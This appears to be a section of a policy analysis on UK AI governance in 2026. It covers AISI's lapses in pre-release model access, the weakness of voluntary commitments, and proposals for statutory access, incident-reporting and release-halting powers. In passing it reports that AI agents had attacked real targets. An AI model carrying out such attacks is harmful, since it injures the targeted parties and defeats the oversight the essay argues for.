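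Access that depends on companies' goodwill can end. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* that AISI would not get to test new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The breach was not permanent, since OpenAI gave AISI access to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But it came just after agents had attacked real targets, when a government that depends on early warning most needed access.

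The Sunak government had said it would consider binding rules if it was not confident in voluntary measures, and it is hard to see how a minister could have felt confident in September 2026. Every company that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish a safety framework, but several never did, and two of the most cooperative companies were now reportedly holding back models.

The business committee thought voluntary cooperation could not stop a company from refusing access, failing to disclose an incident, or going ahead when AISI thinks its model is too dangerous. The last matters most, and the voluntary system's successes are little evidence about that case, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused when they themselves thought it wise. Nobody knows what either would do if AISI asked for a pause and the company disagreed, perhaps with a competitor a few weeks behind.

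Much of the argument for keeping the rules voluntary is that their technical content changes too fast for an Act of Parliament. The argument for statute is mostly about powers, which go out of date more slowly. Parliament could require access before release, set a deadline for reporting incidents, and let a public body halt a release, while leaving the details of containment to guidance that a regulator can revise. Health and safety law has been divided between statute and guidance in this way for decades.

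Even under that arrangement, a power to demand access would be of little use against a developer abroad that publishes its weights and sells nothing in Britain. If AISI exercised the powers, it could also lose some of the trust that makes companies talk to it. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as already in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. A separate regulator that buys its technical advice from AISI would protect that trust better, though it would need its own expert staff to recognise inadequate answers from companies.
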